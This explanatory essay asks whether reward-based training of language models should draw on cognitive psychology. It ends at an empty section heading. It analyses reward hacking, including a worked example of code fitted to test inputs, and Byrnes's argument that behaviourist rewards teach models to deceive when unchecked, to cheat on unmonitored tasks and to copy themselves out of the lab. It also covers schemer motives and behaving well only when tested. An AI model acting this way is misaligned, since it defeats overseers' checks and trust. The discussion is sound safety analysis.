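# Whether cognitive psychology should be built into language models to address the limits of reward-based training

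## Reward training, behaviourism and the proposal to add cognitive psychology

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. To turn one into an assistant, developers train it further with rewards, scoring its answers and adjusting the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This resembles an old idea in psychology, that animals and people repeat behaviour that has been rewarded. Critics therefore compare reward training with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains learning by observable behaviour and its consequences. Many psychologists came to find behaviourism too limited and took up cognitive psychology, the study of the mental processes and representations that produce behaviour, such as memory, attention and reasoning. Some critics argue that developers of language models should do the same and bring theories of cognition into training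 and design. Someone could agree that reward training leaves something out and still doubt that psychology supplies it.

### How reward-based training works

Pre-training comes before any reward-based training. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed it to the network in stretches. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

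Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network still predicts the next token, but on example conversations that people wrote or selected. Reward-based training follows. *Large language models for mental health* (2024) compares the sequence to the making of a psychotherapist, who learns a language, then studies techniques from instructions and examples, and then improves through experience and supervision. The comparison describes the order fairly well but fits the last step less well, because a supervisor can explain what went wrong, while the model usually gets only a number.

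In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a model of which answers people prefer. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater marks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score. A formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model ties the scores to the raters' choices. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

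P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. In this example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater picked A, and about 1.31 if the rater picked B, which leads to a larger correction. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73 because only the difference matters, so a reward of 12 is not a measure of quality on its own.

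Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that answers that scored better than expected become more likely and answers that scored worse become less likely. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, learned in this way through an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, which keeps each update small. (A later method, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly.)

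There is one more term. Left to itself, the algorithm would push the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including odd text unlike anything the raters ever compared, where the scores are least trustworthy. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β is a number that the developers choose. If an answer scores 2 and has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, about 0.23, which leaves 1.77. A β of 1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, which leaves about −0.3. The penalty limits how far the model moves, whether it is improving or exploiting the reward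 model's mistakes. Such exploitation is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the language model's output. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program tests whether the final answer matches; for a coding task, it runs unit tests. The model typically makes several attempts at the same problem. Suppose it makes eight, of which two pass and score 1 and six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so a common form of the algorithm treats the passing attempts as 0.75 better than expected and the failures as 0.25 worse, then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failures less likely. The score doesn't depend on a human rater's preferences, but the check can still be incomplete, since code can pass every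 test and do the wrong thing on other inputs.

In their standard forms, RLHF and RLVR both base the score on what the model wrote or on what its program did. The score does not depend on the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer while it processes a text, but the training update does change the weights that produce them.

### The law of effect, and what came after it

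In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published experiments in which he shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats found the solution by accident, got out and ate, and they escaped faster over repeated trials. Thorndike generalised from such cases to the law of effect, according to which an animal tends to repeat behaviour that has led to a satisfying outcome. B. F. Skinner developed the idea into the theory of operant conditioning, in which rewards strengthen a behaviour and punishments weaken it. He also studied how the timing and frequency of rewards changed what animals did. Behaviourists of this kind held that a science of behaviour could explain it without appeal to the mind.

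Some results did not fit behaviourism well. In a maze experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, rats that had wandered the maze for days without finding food ran it about as well, soon after food was added, as rats that had found food there from the start. They had apparently learned the layout before anyone rewarded them for it. From the 1950s onwards, a growing number of psychologists turned to cognitive psychology, which explains behaviour by what happens between stimulus and response, namely how people encode, store, search and reason from information.

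*A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as explicitly applying operant conditioning. In the same passage, it calls the likeness to Thorndike's law a loose analogy and attributes the mechanism to optimisation algorithms, not psychological intent. The weaker description is safer, and critics dispute how far the comparison with behaviourism goes.

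The analogy fits some features of the training. RLHF usually gives one score for a whole answer, so the algorithm has no direct information about which sentence earned it. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem, and Liu and colleagues liken it to delayed feedback, which slows learning in animals. They also point to reward prediction error, the gap between the reward a learner expected and the reward it got. That gap drives the updates in RLHF, and dopamine neurons in animal brains respond to something similar.

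### The call for cognitive psychology

Liu and colleagues make the proposal in only a few sentences, in Appendix D of the first version of their review. They note an old criticism of behavioural psychology, that it ignores the cognitive processes and mental states that drive behaviour, and extend this criticism to language models. They say that RLHF draws on operant conditioning, concentrates on optimising rewards and often neglects the model's internal states, and they present reward hacking as a consequence. They conclude that the design of language models needs "deeper integration of cognitive psychology" to address these limitations.

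The argument is weakest where it links reward hacking to the neglect of internal states. A reward model can overrate long, confident answers because raters did, and a better reward model might fix that without anyone examining the language model's internals or drawing on psychology. Liu and colleagues list remedies of roughly this kind in another appendix: optimisation constraints whose weights change during training, information-theoretic regularisation of the reward model, and methods that combine several reward signals. None of these comes from a theory of human memory or reasoning, and the appendix does not explain which cognitive theory would prevent which kind of reward hacking.

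Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the review in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference held in Rabat in March 2026. It covers 227 papers, mostly from the main conferences in computational linguistics and machine learning, with some influential preprints, and sorts them by four stages of a model's development and six branches of psychology. Its practical advice is more modest than that in the appendix. They recommend that researchers replace outdated psychological constructs with well-supported ones, find out whether human-like constraints make models easier to interpret, and design evaluations that track internal states as well as outputs. The last recommendation is for better measurement, and researchers could adopt it without changing the training.

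Different branches of psychology are used at different stages of language model development. Developmental psychology appears most in data preparation and pre-training, where researchers have used speech addressed to children as training text or ordered tasks from easy to hard. Behavioural psychology dominates post-training, especially RLHF. Social psychology, personality psychology and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, appear mostly in evaluation and application. Cognitive psychology appears at every stage. Liu and colleagues think this unevenness probably reflects a sensible fit between theories and tasks more than a gap. That view is slightly at odds with the appendix's call for more cognitive psychology.

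Their list of underused theories is even odder given that call. From social psychology they want more work on group dynamics, identity, conformity and cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs). From personality psychology they want theories of how traits develop. The only underused cognitive theory they single out is schema theory, according to which people store knowledge as organised patterns built up through repeated experience. They expect it to help with long contexts and generalisation, but do not connect it to reward hacking.

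Liu and colleagues instead take their ideas for improving the reward from behavioural psychology. One is partial reinforcement, in which the trainer rewards a behaviour only some of the time. Animals trained this way keep going longer once the rewards stop. Another is shaping, in which the trainer rewards closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour, as when a pigeon earns food first for a slight turn of the head and later only for a full circle. Liu and colleagues suggest that variable rewards might keep a model from settling too early on a poor strategy. That may be right, but it would still be behaviourism, only better applied. The case for partial reinforcement also does not carry over directly from animals, because a model whose weights stay fixed after training does not unlearn a habit when the rewards end. They also report that denser feedback, with a score for each token,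 makes RLHF more efficient and more stable. Conditioning theory is consistent with both suggestions, since frequent reward speeds up learning and intermittent reward makes its results last, but a developer has to decide which of these is wanted.

### What language-model papers take from psychology

In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted citations of psychology in language-model research. They collected 25,843 papers from seven leading publication venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, and kept the 3,962 that mentioned language models in the title or abstract. About a quarter of these (1,006) cited at least one work that a scholarly database classed as psychology but not computer science. Together, the 1,006 papers cited 2,544 psychology publications. Citations rose sharply from the middle of 2023, then grew more slowly in the second half of 2024.

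The figure of a quarter overstates psychology's influence, because four of the ten most-cited psychology works are tools for handling ratings: Cohen's and Fleiss's measures of how far raters agree, Spearman's work on correlation, and Likert's scale for measuring attitudes. A researcher who hires three people to label some data and reports their agreement will cite Cohen or Fleiss whatever she believes about the mind. Such papers count towards the 1,006 but have nothing to do with building cognition into a model.

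Dual-process theory, which divides thought into a fast, intuitive mode and a slow, deliberate one, is the most cited theory, with 434 citations. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, follows with 309, and the research programme on heuristics and biases in human judgement has 210. Schema theory, which Liu and colleagues call underused, comes tenth with 109. Operant conditioning is not in the top ten, and none of the six topics into which Jiang and colleagues group the psychology literature is devoted to it. Even if RLHF is applied behaviourism, its practitioners seldom seem to draw on behaviourist research.

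The difference over schema theory probably comes from how each group counted. Jiang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, judge from titles and abstracts which psychology papers involved which theory, and then attributed that theory to every language-model paper that cited one of those papers. A passing citation therefore counts as much as an experiment built around the theory. They acknowledge that citation analysis is a limited way to study collaboration between the fields, and that their sample covers a short period and mainly English-language papers from top AI conferences.

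Jiang and colleagues also closely examined how papers use theory of mind and found four recurring faults. Some authors stretch the concept, treating the Sally–Anne test as equivalent to tests that require reasoning about what one person believes about another person's belief. In the Sally–Anne test, a child must only see that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, not where Anne has since moved it. Other authors cite a few famous studies and miss better-suited ones, or take a finding about brain regions as evidence about social behaviour. Many rely on summaries by other AI researchers instead of the original psychology, so one misreading can spread. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the same faults affect the use of other theories, but they examined only this one closely.

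Neither survey can show that a borrowed theory caused an improvement. If a team adds a module inspired by human working memory and its model's scores rise, the module may have helped because it resembles working memory, or because it added parameters, computation or a second pass over the text. To separate these explanations, the team would have to compare the model with one that has the same extra resources but wasn't designed around psychology. Counting papers cannot replace that comparison, and the count probably overstates the benefits of psychology because failed borrowings are less likely to be published. Researchers can also apply a psychological label to a technique after the fact. Liu and colleagues write that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, puts the slow mode of dual-process theory into operation, but writing out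 steps would help with long division even if dual-process theory were false of people.

### Three jobs for psychology

The proposal is hard to judge partly because "adding psychology" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Psychology can serve as a theory of the human rater. The Bradley–Terry formula is already a very simple theory of this kind, in which each answer has a single worth and the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference in their worth. Real raters disagree and have biases. Liu and colleagues describe one method that represents an answer's worth as a spread of values instead of a point, and another that infers hidden variables to capture how individual users' preferences differ. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward design could draw on prospect theory, according to which people feel losses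 more keenly than equal gains. A method of this sort succeeds if it better predicts the choices of new raters, or if training on its scores yields answers that people like more. Either result would mean that developers have learned something about people, though the language model may be as unlike a human mind as before.

Cognitive psychology can also serve as a blueprint for the model. On this view, a language model would work better if its training or its parts followed some account of human cognition, for instance with separate stores for facts and episodes, or a fast and a slow route to an answer. This is the most natural reading of the call for deeper integration, and testing it requires the controlled comparison described above.

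Cognitive psychology can also be used to measure a model. Researchers give language models personality questionnaires and false-belief tests such as Sally–Anne. How to interpret the scores depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. A questionnaire that measures extraversion well in adults may measure something else in a model trained on thousands of questionnaires. A good test could reveal a problem caused by reward training, but that would not show that a cognitive theory should guide the repair.

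Research that uses language models to study people is less relevant to the proposal. *Large Language Models and Cognitive Science* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 55 publications and discusses, among other topics, whether language models can serve as models of human cognition. A language model could be useful to psychologists in that role even if making it more human would not improve it.

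### The same words for different things

Psychology and machine learning share terms, which makes psychological theories seem easier to apply to language models than they are. In psychology, attention means selective mental focus under some degree of executive control. It is limited, so someone who follows one voice in a crowded room loses most of the others. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, attention is a way of combining information from different tokens. For each token, the network computes a similarity score with the other tokens available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix information from those tokens. If the scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer carries out many such calculations in parallel, with no effort or awareness. Jiang and colleagues say that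 research on selective attention inspired the mechanism, but they warn that using human attention to explain a transformer's behaviour after the fact yields no predictions about new cases.

"Memory" has even more meanings. Psychologists use it for the encoding, storage and recall of experience, and they distinguish working memory, a limited-capacity system for holding and manipulating information over short periods. In writing about language models, the word may refer to the context window (the text a model can process at once), to what the model's weights retain from training, or to an added store that the model can search. Liu and colleagues observe that the "working memory" modules in their survey do not reproduce the human limits, and they leave open whether the modules should. But limited capacity is a large part of the psychological theory, so if a module without the limit improves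 a model, that result provides little evidence about whether human working memory is a good design to copy.

The phrase "internal states" has the same problem, and the proposal depends on it. Critics who accused behavioural psychology of ignoring internal states meant mental ones, such as beliefs and expectations. When the appendix by Liu and colleagues applies the criticism to RLHF a few lines later, the phrase has become "internal model states". A language model certainly has internal states in the sense that activations inside the network affect its outputs. Researchers have to show whether any of these states deserves a name like "belief".

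## Theoretical arguments about whether reward training ignores internal states

The complaint that reward training ignores a model's internal states could mean that the training doesn't change those states, which is false, or that the reward doesn't specify what they should be, which is mostly true. Comparisons with behaviourism tend to obscure this distinction, because behaviourism was a theory for explaining behaviour, while reward training is a procedure for changing it.

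### From behaviourism to reinforcement learning

RLHF and RLVR are kinds of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, it gives the probability of each possible next token given the text so far.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) draws several parallels between reinforcement learning and behaviourism. In both, learning is conditioning through observable events. Behaviourists left internal factors out of their science, and reinforcement learning maximises an observable reward instead of modelling cognition. Behaviourists also held that people and animals learn by the same mechanisms, which reinforcement learning imitates, and repetition stabilises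 a policy much as it forms a habit. Eponon and colleagues think the likeness goes beyond vocabulary, arguing that a reinforcement learner's parameters record which actions led to reward without any structured understanding of why.

Eponon and colleagues draw on Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, the book in which Skinner tried to explain language by conditioning. Skinner had suggested that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to some property of the painting. Chomsky replied that the person might equally have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, and that Skinner could only assign each remark to a different property after hearing it. He also stressed that speakers constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them. Many psychologists took the review to show that a theory of language needs an account of the rules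 in the speaker's head. Eponon and colleagues conclude that behaviourists could not distinguish a learner who knows the rules from one who has memorised the correct responses. This is the best part of their case, and it also applies to any reward that depends only on outputs.

Tolman's rats raise a different difficulty. They learned a maze without reward, and Tolman inferred that they had something like a map of it. Psychologists concluded that reward may mainly affect whether an animal uses what it has learned. Similarly, RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned grammar, facts and programming in pre-training, without rewards for its answers. The comparison is loose, because pre-training corrects the network at every token and the rats got no corrections.

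Eponon and colleagues mainly object that today's AI architectures do not guarantee systematicity, the property that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argue that RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting only patch the failures. They compare these patches to the extra assumption that Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy needed to keep Mercury and Venus near the Sun. Copernicus's system needed no such assumption, because the positions of the two planets' orbits keep them near the Sun.

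But the argument, which Eponon and colleagues take from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, also counts against the cognitivist alternative. Aizawa imagined a machine that builds sentences from words for people and relations, under rules that allow "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The machine has structured representations of the kind that many cognitive scientists favoured, but it lacks systematicity. Replacing conditioning with a theory of mental representation would therefore not be enough, so Eponon and colleagues propose a new architecture.

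Some of their evidence is also out of date. They note that large neural models still struggle with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5% on the first version of the benchmark (ARC Prize Foundation, "Claude Opus 5", July 2026). A high score does not prove that the architecture guarantees systematic reasoning, which is what they ask for, but it makes the lack of a guarantee less worrying in practice.

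Language models do not fit neatly into the genealogy proposed by Eponon and colleagues, which traces deep learning to cognitivism, the outlook behind cognitive psychology, and reinforcement learning to behaviourism. A language model after RLHF is a deep network that developers have adjusted by reinforcement learning, so by their account it descends from both traditions. The network has plenty of internal structure, even though the reward does not take it into account. Reinforcement learning also descends from the mathematics of optimal control, which engineers developed without any theory of animal learning.

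In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He criticises "Reward is enough", in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a reward could produce perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities associated with intelligence. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. They suggest that it would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things are and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov objects that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Because nobody can let a robot learn by trial and error not to kill, a designer would have to build in the prohibitions beforehand, so the knowledge that makes the robot safe would come from the designer and not from the reward.

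This is an argument against the idea that one simple reward is enough. It does not show that the robot would lack internal states, since disposing of a whole family would take a good deal of perception and planning. Developers of language models also do not start from a blank robot, because pre-training and example conversations supply some of the outside knowledge that Glukhov asks for, at least as text about what people consider wrong.

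### How rewards change internal states

Silver and his co-authors anticipated the comparison with behaviourism and rejected it. They wrote, in a passage Glukhov quotes, that reinforcement learning differs "in allowing an agent to construct and use internal state". Existing agents support this claim. Many carry a memory from one step to the next, and many learn a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward will follow from the present situation. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses a value estimate to judge whether an answer scored better than expected. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions and lets the agent compare plans before it acts. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned such a model and used it to play chess, Go and Atari games without being given their rules.

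Glukhov answers that behaviourists allowed for internal states too. Skinner's radical behaviourism granted that an organism behaves as it does because of its current structure, but treated its genetic and environmental history as the proper object of study and its feelings as by-products of that history. Glukhov equates stimuli with states, responses with actions, and reinforcement and punishment with rewards, and concludes that reinforcement learning adds computational techniques to behaviourism without extending it. The comparison is sound for the outer loop of action and reward, but it fits planners badly because building a world model into an agent is a decision about its internals that has no counterpart among stimuli, responses and reinforcers.

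A very small network shows how a reward can alter an internal state on which it does not depend. Suppose that the network multiplies its input, 1, by a weight of 0.5 to get an activation h. It multiplies h by a second weight, 2, and turns the result into the probability of giving answer A:

h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 × h)) ≈ 0.73

The network gives answer A and scores 1 point more than expected. The algorithm then changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on ln P(A), with a step size of 0.1. Since 1 − P(A) is 0.27, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.27 × 2, to about 0.554, and the second by 0.1 × 0.27 × 0.5, to about 2.013. The probability of A rises to about 0.75, as the developer intended, but h also rises from 0.5 to 0.554, although nobody measured or rewarded it. In a large network, the same calculation runs back through every layer.

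A network in which both weights are 1 also gives answer A a probability of 0.73, so it earns the same average reward, but its h is 1. The reward gives no reason to prefer either network. After the same rewarded answer, this network's h rises to about 1.027 and its probability of A to about 0.74, so the same experience changes the two networks by different amounts. In both networks, the reward changed the internal state without specifying what it should be.

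### The claim that RLHF is surface-level

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, calls RLHF "surface-level" because it adjusts a model's outputs without restructuring its internal organisation. Chai argues that the internal representations "remain unconstrained", so a model could behave well and still be "one clever prompt away from misalignment". Chai compares such training to a city with no property rights or traffic laws, where only a large police force keeps order.

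Taken literally, the claim that only the outputs change is wrong, as the small network shows. Calling the internals "unconstrained" also goes too far. To multiply unfamiliar numbers correctly without writing out the steps, for example, a model must compute the product internally. The architecture, the pre-trained weights and the penalty for drifting from the starting model narrow the possibilities further. The police comparison is weakest where Chai relies on it most. In Chai's city, order collapses when the police leave, whereas a model keeps the habits it acquired after RLHF ends and developers usually stop giving rewards. These objections do not refute the weaker claim that many internal organisations could produce the rewarded outputs and that the reward does not determine which one develops.

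The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small share of special conversations to its usual reinforcement learning. The conversations tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The resulting model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. Hostile prompts that badly destabilised the ordinary model had far less effect on this one. OpenAI ran the experiment on its own model, and the benchmarks measure only outputs, not how the model is organised inside. But a purely superficial change would probably not have spread so widely or held up so well against hostile prompts.

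Chai lists four other limitations of RLHF, and none depends on internal states. People cannot supervise an agent that takes thousands of steps. Reward models become unreliable on unfamiliar material. Human preferences conflict with one another. And a system trained hard on a proxy for what people want tends to satisfy the proxy instead of what they want. A model with cognitive psychology built in would still face all four. Chai's own remedy comes from institutional economics. It divides the system into modules that compete for computing resources, so that a module is penalised for bad behaviour. One can evidently agree that output-based rewards leave the internals unspecified without turning to psychology for a remedy.

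### Two coding policies with the same score

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 coding tasks. Each task comes with a few visible tests, and code that passes them all scores 1. Under policy A, the model solves the task. Under policy B, it writes code that gives the right results only for the test inputs. If a sorting task has tests for the lists [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4], policy B's program checks for those lists and returns [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5].

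Both policies score 1 on all 100 tasks, so the reward can't be used to rank them. Training won't separate them either once the model always passes, because every attempt's score then equals the average and the reward produces no update.

The outcome therefore depends on the model's initial behavior and on what it tries during training. Suppose that 10% of its early attempts are real solutions, 30% are programs fitted to the tests, and 60% fail. If training removes the failures and scales up both kinds of success by the same factor, the model ends with 25% real solutions and 75% fitted programs. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithms also reinforce the more common strategy more in total, because the model samples it more often, so fitted programs could end up with an even bigger share. With the same tasks and scoring rule, a model that began with 30% real solutions and 10% fitted programs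 would end with mostly real solutions. Training also cannot reinforce fitted programs if the model never writes one.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model can break the tie, but only in favour of the policy closer to that model. If policy A's programs have become 5 times as likely as they were at the start and policy B's 50 times as likely, then with a β of 0.1 the penalty is about 0.16 for A and 0.39 for B. If the multiples were swapped, the penalty would favour B.

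A developer can also break the tie without looking inside the model. Adding a few hidden test inputs to each task would lower policy B's score to 0 and leave policy A's at 1. Skinner could have approved of this remedy because it changes only the conditions for reward. But the developer has to think of inputs on which the policies differ, so the remedy fails when the difference appears only in situations the developer cannot reproduce. For example, a model might behave well whenever it can tell that it is being tested. A good measurement of internal states would be most useful in such cases.

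The same kind of tie can arise between motives. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three families of motivation that could do equally well in training. A model might seek influence over its own behaviour after training, or something closely connected to that influence, such as reward. It might be a schemer, which seeks that influence as a means to some other goal. Or it might have a mix of other motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. Some writers argue that schemers are likely because many different goals would lead a model to scheme. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the post that introduced the three families, objected that counting goals in this way is worthless without an account of which solutions neural networks tend to find.

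It is also unclear how far a trained habit spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts a model that misbehaved generally after training on insecure code with one that learned to cheat but misbehaved only on graded tasks.

### Byrnes on behaviourist rewards

In the coding example the two policies tie. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the usual kinds of reward will eventually favour the worse policy. He calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on a model's visible actions and the state of the world. A game score is behaviourist in this sense, and so is the output of a reward model that reads a finished answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

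1. Almost every reward in reinforcement learning and language model training is behaviourist.
2. A model can learn a rule from rewards only by sometimes breaking it, and overseers will miss some violations, especially subtle ones.
3. A penalty for lying is then the same thing, in practice, as a penalty for getting caught. "Be honest" fits the rewards imperfectly, and "be honest unless you can get away with it" fits them better.
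4. Reinforcement learning tends to produce models that score well, so a capable learner will come to prefer the rule that fits better.
5. That preference will generalise from small deceptions to large ones. A model that could copy itself out of the laboratory unnoticed would have a powerful helper outside, which is useful for almost any goal.

Byrnes concludes that such an AI would scheme, acting cooperative while watching for chances to do serious harm undetected. He does not claim that it would get the chance, or that it would value reward for its own sake.

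Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per task, undetected cheating earns 1 and detected cheating earns −1, and that overseers check 90 tasks out of 100. A model that is always honest earns 60. A model that always cheats earns 10 − 90, or −80. A model that cheats only on the 10 unchecked tasks earns 54 + 10, or 64, which is more than the honest model earns. But it has to know which tasks the overseers will check. If it can't tell, each act of cheating earns −0.8 on average, far less than honest work. The argument therefore gets stronger as models get better at recognising when nobody is checking.

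Byrnes does not think the complexity of the dishonest rule will stop an AI from learning it, since game-playing agents already learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue. He is equally doubtful about tests in which developers offer the AI a fake chance to escape and penalise it for trying, because the AI may learn only that this particular chance was a trap. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times still wants to get out, and will leave if a riot empties the building and the door is open.

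One critic replied that overseers only have to be good enough that the model in training cannot systematically exploit their mistakes. The critic added that rewards cover a limited period, so a model should want to gather power secretly only if doing so increases its reward within that period. Byrnes answered that a planner can look well beyond the period in which it was rewarded, as his ten-year-old does with a thirty-year career plan. That is a fair point about people, but whether it applies to a given AI depends on whether training produces that capacity for planning.

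He aims the argument mainly at a future AI that learns and plans as he thinks the brain does. He extends it to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he said was not yet true. He thinks RLHF is too weak a form of learning to produce ambitious schemes. He worries more about RLVR, because models trained with it had already lied and cheated, and because more of it could dilute the good behaviour that a model picks up in pre-training.

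A reward can depend on an agent's internal state as well as its behaviour. Curiosity rewards, for example, are higher for events that the agent predicted badly, and researchers have used them to get agents through *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are rare. If the reward is −ln p, where p is the probability that the agent gave to what happened, an agent that gave 90% receives about 0.1 and an agent that gave 10% receives about 2.3. Two agents that act identically in the same world can therefore receive different rewards if their predictions differ. Byrnes also hypothesizes that human drives concerning morality, social life and self-image depend partly on the brain's own state. On this view, a child can feel bad about wanting to cheat even when nobody could find out.

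Another reader objected to Byrnes that a model could also falsely satisfy an imperfect reward for internal states. If developers reward the activations that usually accompany sincerity, the model may learn to produce those activations while it deceives. The new reward could then still teach it to "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", where getting away with it now includes fooling the measurement. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some internal-state rewards, including curiosity, which he thinks makes an AI harder to control. He hoped to explain later how the argument might fail for others.

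He has given a reason to distrust behaviourist rewards, but a reason to trust any particular alternative will have to come from experiments on internal-state rewards. His argument also uses little from cognitive psychology. It doesn't require a theory of memory or attention and relies only on the premises that overseers make mistakes and that a capable learner can find out where.

### Reward as a shaper of cognition

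In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes the computations a network performs. When developers reward a robot for picking up trash, the training strengthens whatever routines led to the reward, such as those for recognising trash, looking for it and putting it away. Turner concludes that the reward signal will not become the main thing the trained agent values for its own sake, and that the reward is not a measure of how good each outcome is.

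If Turner is right about the mechanism, reward training can hardly ignore internal states, because it works by shaping them. The reward may still leave those states unspecified, however. In the coding example, a score of 1 strengthens whichever routines produced the passing code, whether those are routines for solving problems or for fitting tests. Turner's view is also compatible with Byrnes's conclusion, since a preference for breaking rules undetected could be one of the patterns that training reinforces. His claim about what agents value is more contested. Critics have objected that an agent that plans by searching for high reward does have reward as its target, and that whether the claim holds depends on the agent's design. This objection seems right, and it means that the claim does not apply to all of reinforcement learning.

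Bugallo (2026) rejects the premise that behaviourism failed, arguing that cognitivists filled psychology with elaborate models of the mind, and that deep learning then produced complex behaviour from simple associative learning at a large scale. Bugallo draws on Skinner's radical behaviourism, which treated thoughts as covert behaviour that follows the same laws as visible behaviour. Applied to a neural network, this view treats the output layer as overt behaviour and the hidden layers as covert behaviour. A prompt is a combination of stimuli, each generated token becomes part of the stimulus for the next, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, implements the law of effect. Bugallo also argues that the success of language models refutes Chomsky's view that language is too complex for associative learning.

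A plain learning rule can produce abilities that many people thought needed built-in structure, which is a useful corrective to the view that cognitive psychology simply won. But equating gradient descent with the law of effect works better for reward training than for pre-training, where the network gets the correct next token and not just a measure of how well it did. The argument against Chomsky also proves less than it seems to, because language models learn from far more words than any child hears. They show that this kind of learner can acquire language from that much text, but not how children acquire it.

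Bugallo also says that tracing the exact computation behind a behaviour is futile, since different structures could have produced the same behaviour under the same conditions. But the example of the two coding policies suggests that this is a reason to trace the computation. Structures that produce the same behaviour in training can produce different behaviour on a new input, so predicting what a model will do may require finding out which structure it has. A behaviourist can reply that testing the model on more inputs would also settle the matter, and often it would.

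Other researchers want a vocabulary that comes from neither school. Betley (2026) suspects in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that current concepts for language models are holding back safety research, and suggests that better ones might correspond more closely to how training changes a model. He proposes the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. He takes the definition from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which also gives the rule that training favours a pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. In the coding example, a pattern for fitting programs to tests gains influence because the programs pass.

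The approach treats internal computation as important but borrows almost nothing from theories of human cognition, though the word "cognitive" may suggest otherwise. Redwood Research says that the motivations in this model merely help to predict an AI's decisions from its inputs, and that the network need not contain anything structured like a motive or a belief. Betley likewise judges concepts by whether they help people understand, predict and align models, not by whether they resemble human thought.

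Its value depends on whether anyone can measure the selection it describes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team reports checking it on different training pipelines and models. Such a method could show whether test-fitting was becoming more common in the two coding policies while training was still under way, and which tasks were rewarding it.

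## Experiments and incidents that show where reward training fails

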